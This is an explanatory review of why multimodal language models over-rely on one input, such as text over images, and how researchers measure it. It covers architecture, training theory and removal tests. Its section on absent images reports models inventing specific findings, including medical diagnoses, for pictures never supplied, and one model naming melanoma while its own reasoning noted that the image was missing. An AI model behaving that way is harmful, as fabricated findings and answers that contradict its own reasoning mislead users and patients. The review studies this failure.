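# Modality imbalance in multimodal language generation: why models favour one kind of input and how the balance is measured

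## What modality imbalance is and how models combine their inputs

Modality imbalance is the tendency of a model that reads several kinds of input to rely on one of them more than that input's information or reliability justifies. Researchers study it mostly in multimodal language models, which take text together with images, sound, video or data and reply in text. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The model sees a photograph of a pizza with slices of green pepper and is asked which green vegetable is on it, but the prompt includes a caption that falsely mentions broccoli florets. A model that relies on the caption answers "broccoli". On a thousand questions about everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model that reads images and text, got 79% right without captions and 29% right with false ones, even though the prompts warned it that the text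 might contain errors.

### The basic terms

A modality is a kind of input: text, images, audio, video, or structured data. Structured data means tables, knowledge graphs (facts stored as links between things, such as "Paris is the capital of France"), the values behind a chart, and time series such as hourly temperatures.

Grounding means that what a model writes depends on the inputs in its prompt. Commonsense grounding is a stricter standard, because the text has to fit both everyday knowledge and the scene or data at hand. For example, if a picture shows a cook asleep, a sentence about the cook stirring soup fits everyday knowledge but not the scene.

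Balance between inputs should not mean that each counts equally, because their usefulness depends on the task. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) points out that facial expressions often outweigh speech in judging sentiment. A question about a picture, however, needs both the words and the picture. *OPD-V* (2026), a paper on training models that read images and text, defines the imbalance as disproportionate dependence on text and does not require equal contributions. In many experiments, researchers determine what counts as disproportionate by putting the right answer in a particular input, so they know which input holds it.

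When a model favours text, the imbalance is usually called text dominance. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by the model's internals, as too much attention to text and too little use of other inputs. A broader definition, any undue reliance on text, fits more of the evidence because many studies examine only the models' answers.

### Weak perception, priors and preferences

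A model that writes "broccoli" may have failed to recognise the pepper, which is weak perception. It may have seen so many broccoli pizzas in training that it would give the same answer without the picture or the caption; researchers call this expectation a prior. Or it may have read both inputs correctly, had no prior expectation, and still followed the caption, which is a preference for one input in the prompt over another. Published work often fails to separate these causes, although they need different fixes. A better image encoder would help with weak perception but do little about a preference for captions.

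Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, illustrate a prior with a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A model with a prior towards parrots may answer "parrot", though no caption mentions one. To check that the model has such a prior, they first have it complete the sentence without any image, and they keep only the pictures for which it favours the expected answer.

Two studies suggest that when a model ignores a picture, the cause is often something other than weak perception. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and collected 83 cases in which the output of one model, Qwen3-VL, barely changed. Zhang then trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder. For all six models tested, the classifier distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, compared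 with about 50% for guessing. Yet the models' preferred answer token changed in only 2 to 11% of the cases. Qwen3-VL's low figure partly reflects how the cases were selected, but the other five models were not used in the selection, and their figures were still only 6 to 11%. The experiment shows that the blur affected the encoders' output, but detecting a blur is easier than identifying what it covers, so it is unclear how much of the information needed to answer the question remained in that output.

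*Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) uses a more direct control. The researchers gave models two contradictory pieces of evidence and counted how often the reply mentioned the contradiction. The models detected contradictions between two images about as easily as between two texts, but did far worse with one image and one text. Poor image recognition alone would not explain this gap, because it should also have caused trouble with two images. The researchers also chose tasks that a model should not be able to solve from its training alone. This is less certain for everyday photographs, where the answer can sometimes be guessed, than for their companion experiment, which used contradictory English and Chinese news about invented events.

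A model may follow the text over the image only because the text is easier, so a test of its preference has to account for difficulty. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show models a red square with a sentence saying it is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. They vary the difficulty of the picture and the sentence, measure how certain the model is from each one alone, and look for the "balance point" at which it follows the two equally often. If a model reaches this point only when the text is much easier than the picture, it has a standing preference for images. The Qwen models they tested lean towards images, and the LLaVA models are neutral or lean towards text.

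### How a multimodal language model is built

Many current models follow the template that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out for their model LLaVA:

1. The builders start from a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers.
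2. An encoder cuts the image into patches and outputs one vector per patch. LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching pictures to their captions.
3. A projector converts the patch vectors to the size of the word vectors. In LLaVA it is a single matrix W of learned weights, so that H = W · Z, where Z holds the patch vectors and H the resulting image tokens.
4. The image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time, each time consulting everything that came before.

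*X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a later version, turns an image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the projector expands to 5,120 numbers each. The number of image tokens varies by model, and *CoVeR* (2026) lists 729 per image for LLaVA-OneVision, 391 for Qwen2.5-VL and 300 for Qwen3-VL in its own set-up. A model answering a question of a dozen words therefore also processes hundreds of image tokens.

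The probability of an answer x₁, x₂, …, x_L is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | image, text) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, text, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability for the answers in the training data. Liu and colleagues did it in two stages. The first used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and changed only the projector. The second used 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning, and changed the projector and the language model but not the encoder. Text-only GPT-4 wrote the examples for the second stage from captions and object coordinates.

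Because the formula scores only text tokens, a model can also improve its score by getting better at language without using the image. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found this in a small model that they trained on raw pixels, without a pretrained encoder. On scanned documents, its loss (the average error in predicting the next token) fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the progress was in language. The same language model with a pretrained encoder drew far more from the documents, which shows that the formula allows a model to neglect the image but does not force it to.

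Newer models mostly make this design larger. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts. Its projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token, and the model also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The developers trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on about a trillion, mixing in plain text to preserve its language ability.

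Other designs bring the image in differently. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps it out of the text sequence and accesses it through separate layers. Emu3 converts images into codes in the same vocabulary as words. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder and passes pixel patches through a light conversion step. Vankadaru and DuTell compared eleven models across eight such designs and found that priors overrode images in all of them, so the problem is hard to attribute to the projector.

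### Attention and the softmax

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention. At each position the model compares a vector for that position, the query q, with a vector for each token j that it can consult, the key kⱼ. The comparison yields a score, sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the two vectors. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

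The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each token also has a value vector vⱼ, which carries the content it passes on. The output is the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Suppose that in the pizza prompt the caption's word "broccoli" has a score of 2, an image patch of green pepper has a score of 1, and a patch of plain cheese has a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For simplicity, each value is a single number: −1 for evidence of broccoli, +1 for evidence of pepper, and 0 for cheese. The output is −0.665 + 0.245 = −0.42, which favours broccoli. The pepper patch would need a score of 2 to bring the output to 0. Because the weights must add up to 1, increasing one token's weight reduces the total weight left for the others.

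If both image scores drop by 2, to −1 and −2, the relative weights of the two patches stay at 73 to 27, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A model given only the image would behave exactly as before. When the caption is included, however, the weight of "broccoli" rises to 0.936 and that of the pepper patch falls to 0.047.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan propose this mechanism to explain their own results. An offset between modalities cancels out when a model compares two images or two texts, and does harm only when the model has to weigh an image against a text. This would also explain why further training on each modality separately doesn't remove the offset, since such training never exposes it. When the researchers manually raised the attention on the neglected input, the models reported more of the contradictions, which gives the account some causal support.

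A real model runs many attention operations in parallel in each of its dozens of layers. Text tokens absorb information from image tokens as they pass through these layers, so a later layer that attends mostly to text may still be using information from the image. For this reason, Wu, Tang and colleagues, whose study relies on attention shares, treat those shares as diagnostic and not as measures of cause.

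### Omni-modal models and structured data

An omni-modal model takes text, images and audio, and often video, in one network. Most commonly, developers add an audio encoder beside the image encoder and put all the tokens in the same sequence. The model can then favour any of three or more inputs. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports a test in which text, image and audio each led to a different answer. A Baichuan model chose the image's answer 49.0% of the time, and a Qwen model chose the audio's answer 44.6% of the time. The input a model favoured was often not the one it reasoned from best when given only one input.

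Some recent models learn from several modalities from the start, instead of having an encoder added to a finished language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as one of these models. Qwen3.5 also uses full attention in only one layer out of four and a linear form that needs less compute in the rest, so the softmax arithmetic above applies to only part of the network.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that joint training on images and text cures imbalance. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the items on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. The test concerns recall, with no picture in the prompt, so it does not measure imbalance directly. But the result counts against the idea that joint training merges images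 and text into one store of knowledge.

Structured data can enter a model as text. A table becomes lines of cells with separators between them, and a knowledge graph becomes a list of short statements. The network processes these as ordinary text tokens, so a preference for a table over a paragraph is a preference between two kinds of text. Qwen3-VL also uses text to represent some of the information in pictures and video. Part of its training data pairs document pages with transcriptions that write the tables in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the model receives the time of each group of video frames as text.

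The alternative is to use an encoder, as for images. ChatTS does this for time series and GraphGPT for graphs. Some of the information is still given as text. Wu, Tang and colleagues note that in time-series tasks, the written instructions contain the scaling factors for the data. Relying on the instructions is therefore partly what the task requires, so a high share of attention to text is weaker evidence of imbalance than it would be for a photograph. Charts are usually given as images, and the model has to read the values off them.

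### From classifiers to generators

Researchers knew about modality imbalance before they had a term for it. By 2017, models that answered questions about pictures were guessing from the question alone so often that researchers rebuilt a standard test, pairing each question with similar images that called for different answers. The pizza photograph comes from the rebuilt test, VQAv2.

The term "modality imbalance" grew out of work on classifiers, which read several inputs, such as a video's frames and its soundtrack, and output a single label. Aerni and colleagues trace it from papers by Wang and colleagues in 2020 and Peng and colleagues in 2022 to work on vision-language models that rely too much on text. Other authors used the terms "modality laziness" or "modality bias". In a classifier, imbalance arises during training. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal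 Instruction Tuning* (2025) says that dominant modalities suppress weaker ones and leave part of the network undertrained. The theory of competition between modalities starts from this effect.

Researchers could check for this in a classifier by testing or freezing the part of the network that served each input. That is not easy in a multimodal language model because its parts are too entangled. *Dynamic Mixture* tracked how far the weights of the language model and the image encoder moved during training, and found that which moved further depended on the task. For generators, "modality imbalance" also covers how a trained model uses its inputs when it writes an answer. A model can have one kind of imbalance without the other, since the language model may make little use of a well-trained encoder, as in Zhang's blurring experiment.

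### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain how training makes a model favour one input, usually for networks simple enough to analyse, but it does not show how large the effect is in a real model. A removal test takes one input away and measures how much the output or the accuracy changes. This shows whether the model was using that input, but if the model does just as well without the picture, the test cannot show whether it ignored the picture or did not need it.

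Conflict tests, such as the pizza example, give a model contradictory inputs so that its answer shows which one it followed. Their weakness is that flat contradictions may be rare in ordinary use. Pictures of unlikely scenes, such as the pirate's eagle, similarly create a conflict between an input and the model's prior, and they strain commonsense grounding the most.

Measurements of attention and other internal signals can locate the layer at which information from an input stops affecting the answer. These measurements alone show only correlation, so to establish a cause, researchers have to alter the signal and see the answer change. Attempts to correct the imbalance provide practical evidence of what shifts the balance, which may not be what caused the imbalance.

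## Why joint training favours one input: the theory

A model can come to rely on one input even when another holds the same information. Suppose a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, has to predict a number s from the inputs 2s and s. Its prediction is w₁ · 2s + w₂ · s, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 predict s exactly. The model could use only the larger input (weights 0.5 and 0), only the smaller one (0 and 1), or a mixture.

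Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. The first input is always twice the second, so w₁ moves twice as far. With both weights starting at zero, a step size of 0.1 and an average s² of 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.1 after one step and 0.3 and 0.15 after two. They settle at 0.4 and 0.2, so the larger input supplies 80% of the prediction.

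The shares are unequal because the inputs differ in scale, and halving the first input would make them equal. The imbalance does no harm while both inputs are intact. But if the larger input drops to zero after training, the prediction falls to a fifth of the correct value.

Depth strengthens the effect. If each input passes through two weights in a row, all starting at 0.01, each weight also changes in proportion to its partner, so the weights grow faster as they get larger. With very small training steps, the larger input ends up supplying 99.3% of the prediction. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of which solution training reaches when many would fit, describes a similar tendency in linear classifiers, where networks that give each input its own chain of weights tend to learn solutions that use few inputs.

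### Competition between encoders

Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best network trained on a single modality could outperform one trained jointly on several. Huang, Lin and colleagues proved in *Modality Competition* (2022) that this can happen in a simple nonlinear network.

Their artificial data has K classes. Each class has a characteristic feature in each modality, and an example contains the feature of its own class, traces of a few others, and noise. In a small fraction of examples (μ₁ for the first modality, μ₂ for the second), that class feature is too faint to identify the class. Either modality alone is therefore usually enough to identify the class.

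The network has one encoder per modality, each a single layer of neurons with small random starting weights. It scores each class by adding the outputs of the neurons assigned to that class in both encoders. Researchers call this late fusion because the network combines the modalities only at the end. A neuron outputs zero for negative inputs. For small positive inputs, its output grows as the input raised to a power q, where q is at least 3, and for larger inputs it grows linearly.

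Training has two phases. Let Γ measure how well an encoder's best neuron matches the feature of a class. While Γ is small, each training step changes it approximately as follows, where η is the step size and A is roughly constant:

Γ → Γ + η · A · Γ^(q−1)

Because the exponent is at least 2, the encoder with the larger Γ increases its lead. For example, suppose q = 3, A is the same for both encoders, the steps are very small, and the encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the leading encoder reaches 1, the other has reached only about 0.10, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 10. In the second phase, the leading encoder's neurons enter their linear range and the network begins to classify the training examples correctly. The error that drives learning shrinks, and the lagging encoder stays near its starting level until training is almost over.

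The random starting weights and the strength of each modality's signal determine which encoder leads. The modality with the stronger signal is more likely to lead, but the weaker one still has a real chance even when the gap in strength is extreme. The outcome is determined separately for each class, so one network can end up using images for some classes and text for others.

Huang and colleagues prove that a network trained on one modality has a test error of about μ₁ or μ₂, depending on the modality, while a network trained on both has a test error of about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins. Both kinds of network fit their training data perfectly. Suppose the right feature is too faint in 1% of examples for the first modality (μ₁) and 3% for the second (μ₂), and the first wins 70% of the time. The joint network then errs on 1.6% of examples, compared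 with 1% for the better single-modality network. A network that used both inputs well would fail only when both features were faint, which is 0.03% of the time if the two events are independent.

The theorem guarantees less about a losing encoder than the paper suggests. It shows that the encoder's own test error is at least 1/K, which the paper likens to random guessing. But a random guess among K classes is wrong (K−1)/K of the time. An encoder would have an error of 1/K if it failed on a single class, and the paper's experiment shows this more limited kind of failure. In a classification task with pictures and text, the jointly trained image encoder scored zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that an image-only network could partly recognise.

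The proof covers only late fusion. In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) also found competition in networks that combine their inputs earlier. They retrained each network with one input blanked out to learn how it would treat the other input without competition. Then they measured how much of that behaviour a linear function could recover from the joint network's internal features. Joint networks typically had a preferred modality, which suffered less from the competition but did not always dominate the others.

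*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the problem to the layers that combine the modalities. Neurons there often respond to several unrelated features. If a useful feature from one modality shares neurons with noise from another, the network may suppress both. The paper adds that networks tend towards simple solutions with few independent directions, which encourages this sharing. On this account, a network can stop using a modality even when that modality's encoder works well.

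### Greedy learning

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes the greedy learner hypothesis, in which chance matters less. The hypothesis holds that a jointly trained network relies on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. It assumes that every modality carries some information about the answer, that some carry more than others, and that networks learn from them at different speeds. Experiments support the hypothesis, but it has not been proved.

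The researchers used networks with two branches, one per modality, that exchange information at several layers. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two. To see how much one branch gains from the other modality, they cut the exchange and measured the fraction of its accuracy that the branch lost, which they call the conditional utilization rate. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour.

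To separate chance from systematic preference, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained dozens of networks on each task, some with two different modalities and, as a control, some with two copies of the same one. With copies, the difference between the two rates averaged zero. With different modalities, it averaged about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for handwritten digits, and 0.1 for front and back views of objects. A single training run can favour either input by chance, but networks consistently favour one only when the inputs differ.

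The digit task shows how much a misleading input that is learned quickly can lower accuracy. Each example had a greyscale image and a coloured one. Colour predicted the digit almost perfectly in the training set but hardly helped in the test set. A network that read only the greyscale image scored 99%, while the joint network scored 45%. Part of that drop comes directly from the way the joint network averages the predictions of its greyscale and colour branches.

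The evidence that speed causes the preference is less firm. The researchers estimated speed from the size of the weight updates, and across networks this estimate closely tracked the utilization rates. But when they evened out the speeds during training, the average imbalance on gestures fell only from about 0.4 to 0.3. Boosting one branch or the other at random, without measuring speed, lowered it to about 0.1. A penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights to zero, increased the imbalance on the object task. That fits the tendency towards solutions that use few inputs.

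A modality that a network learns quickly may also be useful enough to justify the network's reliance on it. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) trained small late-fusion networks from scratch to judge sentiment in video clips from words, voice and face. The error on text fell quickly while the errors on sound and video hardly moved, and the joint network's learning curve followed the text-only curve. On one of their datasets, text and video together reached 74% accuracy, against 55% for sound and video, so heavy reliance on text was at least partly justified. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that how quickly a network fits a modality is a poor guide to how useful that modality is, which can only be measured on new data. Text also had a head start in this experiment because its features came from BERT, a language model already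 trained on a large body of writing. Only the layers on top of those features started from scratch.

### A phase that uses only one input

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) calculates how long a network can use only one modality during joint training. It studies linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because their training is simple enough to solve. As in the two-weight chains above, learning starts slowly from small weights and then speeds up.

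For a late-fusion network with two layers and a single number from each modality, the calculation needs three quantities:

- a, the covariance of the first input with the target
- b, the covariance of the second input with the target, where b is positive and smaller than a
- r, the covariance of the second input with whatever part of the target the first input leaves unexplained

If the network learns the first input at time t₁ and the second at time t₂, then for very small starting weights

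t₂ / t₁ = 1 + (a − b) / |r|

Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, r equals b, and the network takes twice as long to learn the second input as the first. If the inputs overlap so much that r falls to 0.1, it takes eleven times as long. In the opening example, the inputs overlap completely. The larger input explains the whole target, so r is zero and the network never learns the smaller input. The smaller input's remaining 0.7% share in the two-weight chains is left over from the starting weights, and it shrinks towards zero as those weights are made smaller.

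The order in which the network learns from its inputs depends on covariance, which changes with scale. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies its covariance with the target by ten but adds no information. The network can therefore learn first from the less useful input, a result the paper calls superficial preference.

A linear network that combines its inputs at the first layer learns from both modalities together. The later it combines them, the longer it spends learning from only one. With enough data, this phase eventually ends. But a network with more weights than it needs can fit all its training examples, including their noise, while it is still using one modality. The bias then becomes permanent because no training error is left for learning the other modality.

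### Two arguments about generators

Models that write text are also trained on far more text than anything else. Wu, Tang and colleagues describe a common explanation for text dominance, which is that the language model was trained on trillions of text tokens, while the image encoder was trained on a much smaller collection. Text also carries more information per token than raw images or sound, which gives the model shortcuts.

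Deng and colleagues, who ran the pizza test, turned the data argument into a theorem. Let N be the number of text-only training examples and M the number that combine text with another modality, and let the model minimise its average loss over all of them. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected losses on new data obey

loss on text-only data ≤ ε_text + M/(N+M) · ε_cross + g

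loss on multimodal data ≤ ε_multi + N/(N+M) · ε_cross + g

Here ε_text and ε_multi are the lowest losses that any allowed setting of the weights could reach on text-only and multimodal data. The term ε_cross is the largest gap between the two expected losses for any single setting of the weights, and g shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the transformer's weights and the loss are bounded and that examples are drawn independently. If text-only examples outnumber multimodal ones nine to one, the cross term is multiplied by 0.1 in the text bound and by 0.9 in the multimodal bound. The researchers suggest that the higher loss on multimodal data may lead models to favour text.

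That last step does not follow from the theorem. Both inequalities are upper limits, and a higher limit does not imply a higher loss. The theorem also compares text-only prompts with prompts that contain text and images. It does not cover prompts in which a caption and an image disagree, so it cannot predict which one the model will follow. Concluding that the model favours captions requires the added assumption that a model relies on whichever kind of input it handles best. Deng and colleagues' model also learns from one pooled dataset, whereas LLaVA's builders started with a trained language model and added images later.

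Their data does offer some support for the general idea. When they removed the text-only examples from a small fine-tuning set while keeping its size constant, the model began to reject text indiscriminately. The mix of examples can evidently change how much a model relies on text, at least during fine-tuning.

*TimeSense* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training loss itself favours text. Models that answer questions about time series usually learn from written answers alone. The researchers plotted the loss token by token and found that words contributed much more than numbers taken from the series. Training therefore mostly rewards better wording, and the model can gradually stop using the series. When the model generated tokens about the series, its attention went mainly to the written instructions. The researchers added a second loss that requires the model to reconstruct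 the series.

Splitting tokens into words and numbers shows only roughly which ones depend on the series. In "the temperature rises until noon and peaks at 31", the word "rises" depends on the data as much as "31" does, but a number may also just repeat one from the question. A better measure would compare the loss on each token with and without the series. Ge, Li and Qiu's grey-image test on scanned documents came close to this.

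### What carries over to pretrained models

The proofs about competition and the single-modality phase assume that every part of the network starts from small random weights. Huang and colleagues exclude pretrained encoders from their analysis, but suggest that pretraining helps because it gives each modality good features. Two of the experiments are consistent with this. In the gesture task, joint training beat the best single-modality network by 2.2 percentage points from random weights and by 4.2 with pretrained weights, although the single-modality scores varied by about two points between runs. Kaffeza and colleagues got slightly better results with text and video when they trained each encoder separately before combining them. Neither set of reported results shows whether the networks used their inputs more evenly.

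A multimodal language model has a different starting point, because its language side is fully trained before any image tokens arrive. Under competition theory, this head start might give text an advantage, but it cannot by itself decide which input a model follows. The Qwen models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested lean towards images, although they too are built on language models. *MaLoRA* (2025) attributes text dominance to the keys that the model computes for image tokens, which fall outside the range that the language model's attention learned to handle. That would be a poor fit between two trained parts, which competition during training need not have caused.

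The prediction about redundant inputs carries over best. For each token, the training signal depends on the gap between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose a training picture shows a cook stirring soup, and the preceding words alone lead the model to give "soup" a probability of 0.95. The gap is only 0.05, so training on this token does little to strengthen the model's use of the picture. If the words had led the model to give "soup" a probability of only 0.05, the gap would be 0.95, and training would push the model strongly towards using the picture. This follows from the loss formula and holds for any architecture. It also explains how training can strengthen priors about everyday scenes while teaching the model little about checking them against pictures.

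Two other predictions apply less well to multimodal language models. In the opening example, 2s had an advantage over s because of its larger scale, but transformers rescale token vectors inside each layer, which removes much of that advantage. The theory of linear networks also predicts a shorter single-modality phase when inputs are combined early. LLaVA combines its inputs early, yet LLaVA models are often text-dominant. The linear result assumes that both sides start untrained, so this observation doesn't refute it, but the observation does suggest that early fusion does little to prevent imbalance when the language model is already trained.

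Researchers have also measured unequal gradients in large models. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned models that generate both text and images, and found larger gradients from the text loss than from the image loss in most layers of the language model. The dominant loss and the size of the gap varied with the task, the layer and the stage of training. Because these gradients come from two kinds of output, they are weak evidence about which input a model relies on. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) found that the ratio of gradient sizes indicated failed image generation, but not whether the two goals pulled the weights in opposite directions.

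Several predictions remain untested in generators. If chance at the start of training matters, retraining the same model from different random weights should sometimes change which input it favours, as happened in the small networks with duplicated inputs. None of these works tried this with a full-size generator, where only the projector would normally start from random weights. Testing the data argument would require training otherwise identical models on different proportions of text-only and multimodal data, then giving them prompts in which the inputs conflict. The fine-tuning result from Deng and colleagues is the nearest existing test, but it used only 1,000 examples and began with a model that already relied too heavily on captions.

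## Tests that take an input away

Suppose that in a removal test, a model answers 100 four-option questions about pictures and gets 80 right with the pictures and 60 without them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divide the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score, which is 60/80, or 0.75, in this example.

That figure overstates how much the model could work out without the pictures, because random guessing would have produced 25 right answers. Subtracting 25 from both numbers gives 35/55, or 0.64. The correction matters more when there are fewer options. On yes/no questions, where guessing would produce 50 right answers, the same two accuracies would give 10/30, or 0.33.

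The result depends on the questions as well as the model. If accuracy barely falls without the pictures, the model can answer many of the questions from their wording, general knowledge or memory of the test, which is a weakness in the benchmark.

Totals also don't show how answers to individual questions changed. A rise from 60 to 80 correct answers could mean that adding the pictures made 20 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, or that it made 35 wrong answers right and 15 right answers wrong. The pictures affect many more answers in the second case, but the mirage score is the same.

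Researchers can remove the question instead of the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, reports both tests. The question-free test keeps the image and any answer options, because earlier work found that language models could often pick the right option without seeing the question.

### From question-only baselines to filtered benchmarks

The oldest form of the test is the question-only baseline, a model trained to answer questions about pictures without receiving the pictures. Such models did well on early benchmarks because some answers were much more common than others. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, give the example of counting questions. If "two" is the most frequent answer to "How many ...?", a model can often be right without the image.

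Researchers responded by changing the data, first in VQAv2, the rebuilt test from 2017. In 2018, VQA-CP rearranged existing questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test sets. If "two" is the most common answer to counting questions in training, another number is the most common in the test, and a model that has learned to favour "two" loses accuracy.

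Later benchmarks filtered out questions that models could answer without the image. MMMU-Pro, a 2024 revision of the college-level benchmark MMMU, dropped those that text-only language models could solve. But this removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 still got 829 of the 1,730 questions right, or 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. Newer models may be able to answer more questions from general knowledge, or their training data may have included these questions, since the benchmark is public.

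### Descriptions of absent images

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether models detect a missing image. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, from medicine to street scenes, and sent them without images. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 classified each reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

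Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%. The invented details were specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro reported 98 people in a missing image of a crowd. Benchmark prompts commonly include an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and adding one raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100%.

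Wording can change the rate even more sharply. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three newer models to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole from an image that was not attached. The prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies when the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", but refused all 100 times when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion". GPT-5.4 still named a disease after the same change.

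*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of the 11,700 replies. Most of those diagnoses came from GPT-5.4, which produced some for every patient description. Claude Opus 4.7 invented diagnoses for 6 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented any. The lower overall rate is not evidence of progress since Phantom-0, because Vohra used different questions and required replies in a fixed format with separate fields for reasoning and diagnosis.

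In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named melanoma. A reader would miss this problem in ordinary replies that didn't use this format.

Another version of the test replaces the image instead of removing it. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models each question with the right image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black rectangle. They report mirage rates, the share of all cases in which a model answered despite an unsuitable image, of 57.3 to 75.0%. The maximum is 75% because the total includes the right images. When shown an unsuitable image, the models answered 76 to 100% of the time. Asking the models to classify the image first helped the stronger ones, but the weaker ones still treated most images as relevant.

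These rates measure whether a model notices a missing or mismatched picture, which is a different skill from using the right one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that ordinary training data pair each question with its own image, so training never corrects a model's response to a missing image. They suggest that the model responds as if it had the image the question makes most likely. This would explain the confident detail, but they assume it in their analysis and did not observe it inside a model.

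### Accuracy without images

To measure the mirage score, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro with and without images on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts were the same each time and did not mention that images were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

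The paper gives exact counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. The corrected scores in the table below subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, taken as 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, whose questions have five options (A to E).

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
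| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
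| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Correcting for guessing lowers the average of these nine scores from 0.63 to 0.47. The effect should be even larger on VQA-RAD, where all the test questions are yes/no. A model with 75% accuracy on such questions would have a mirage score of 0.67 if it guessed at random when the image was missing.

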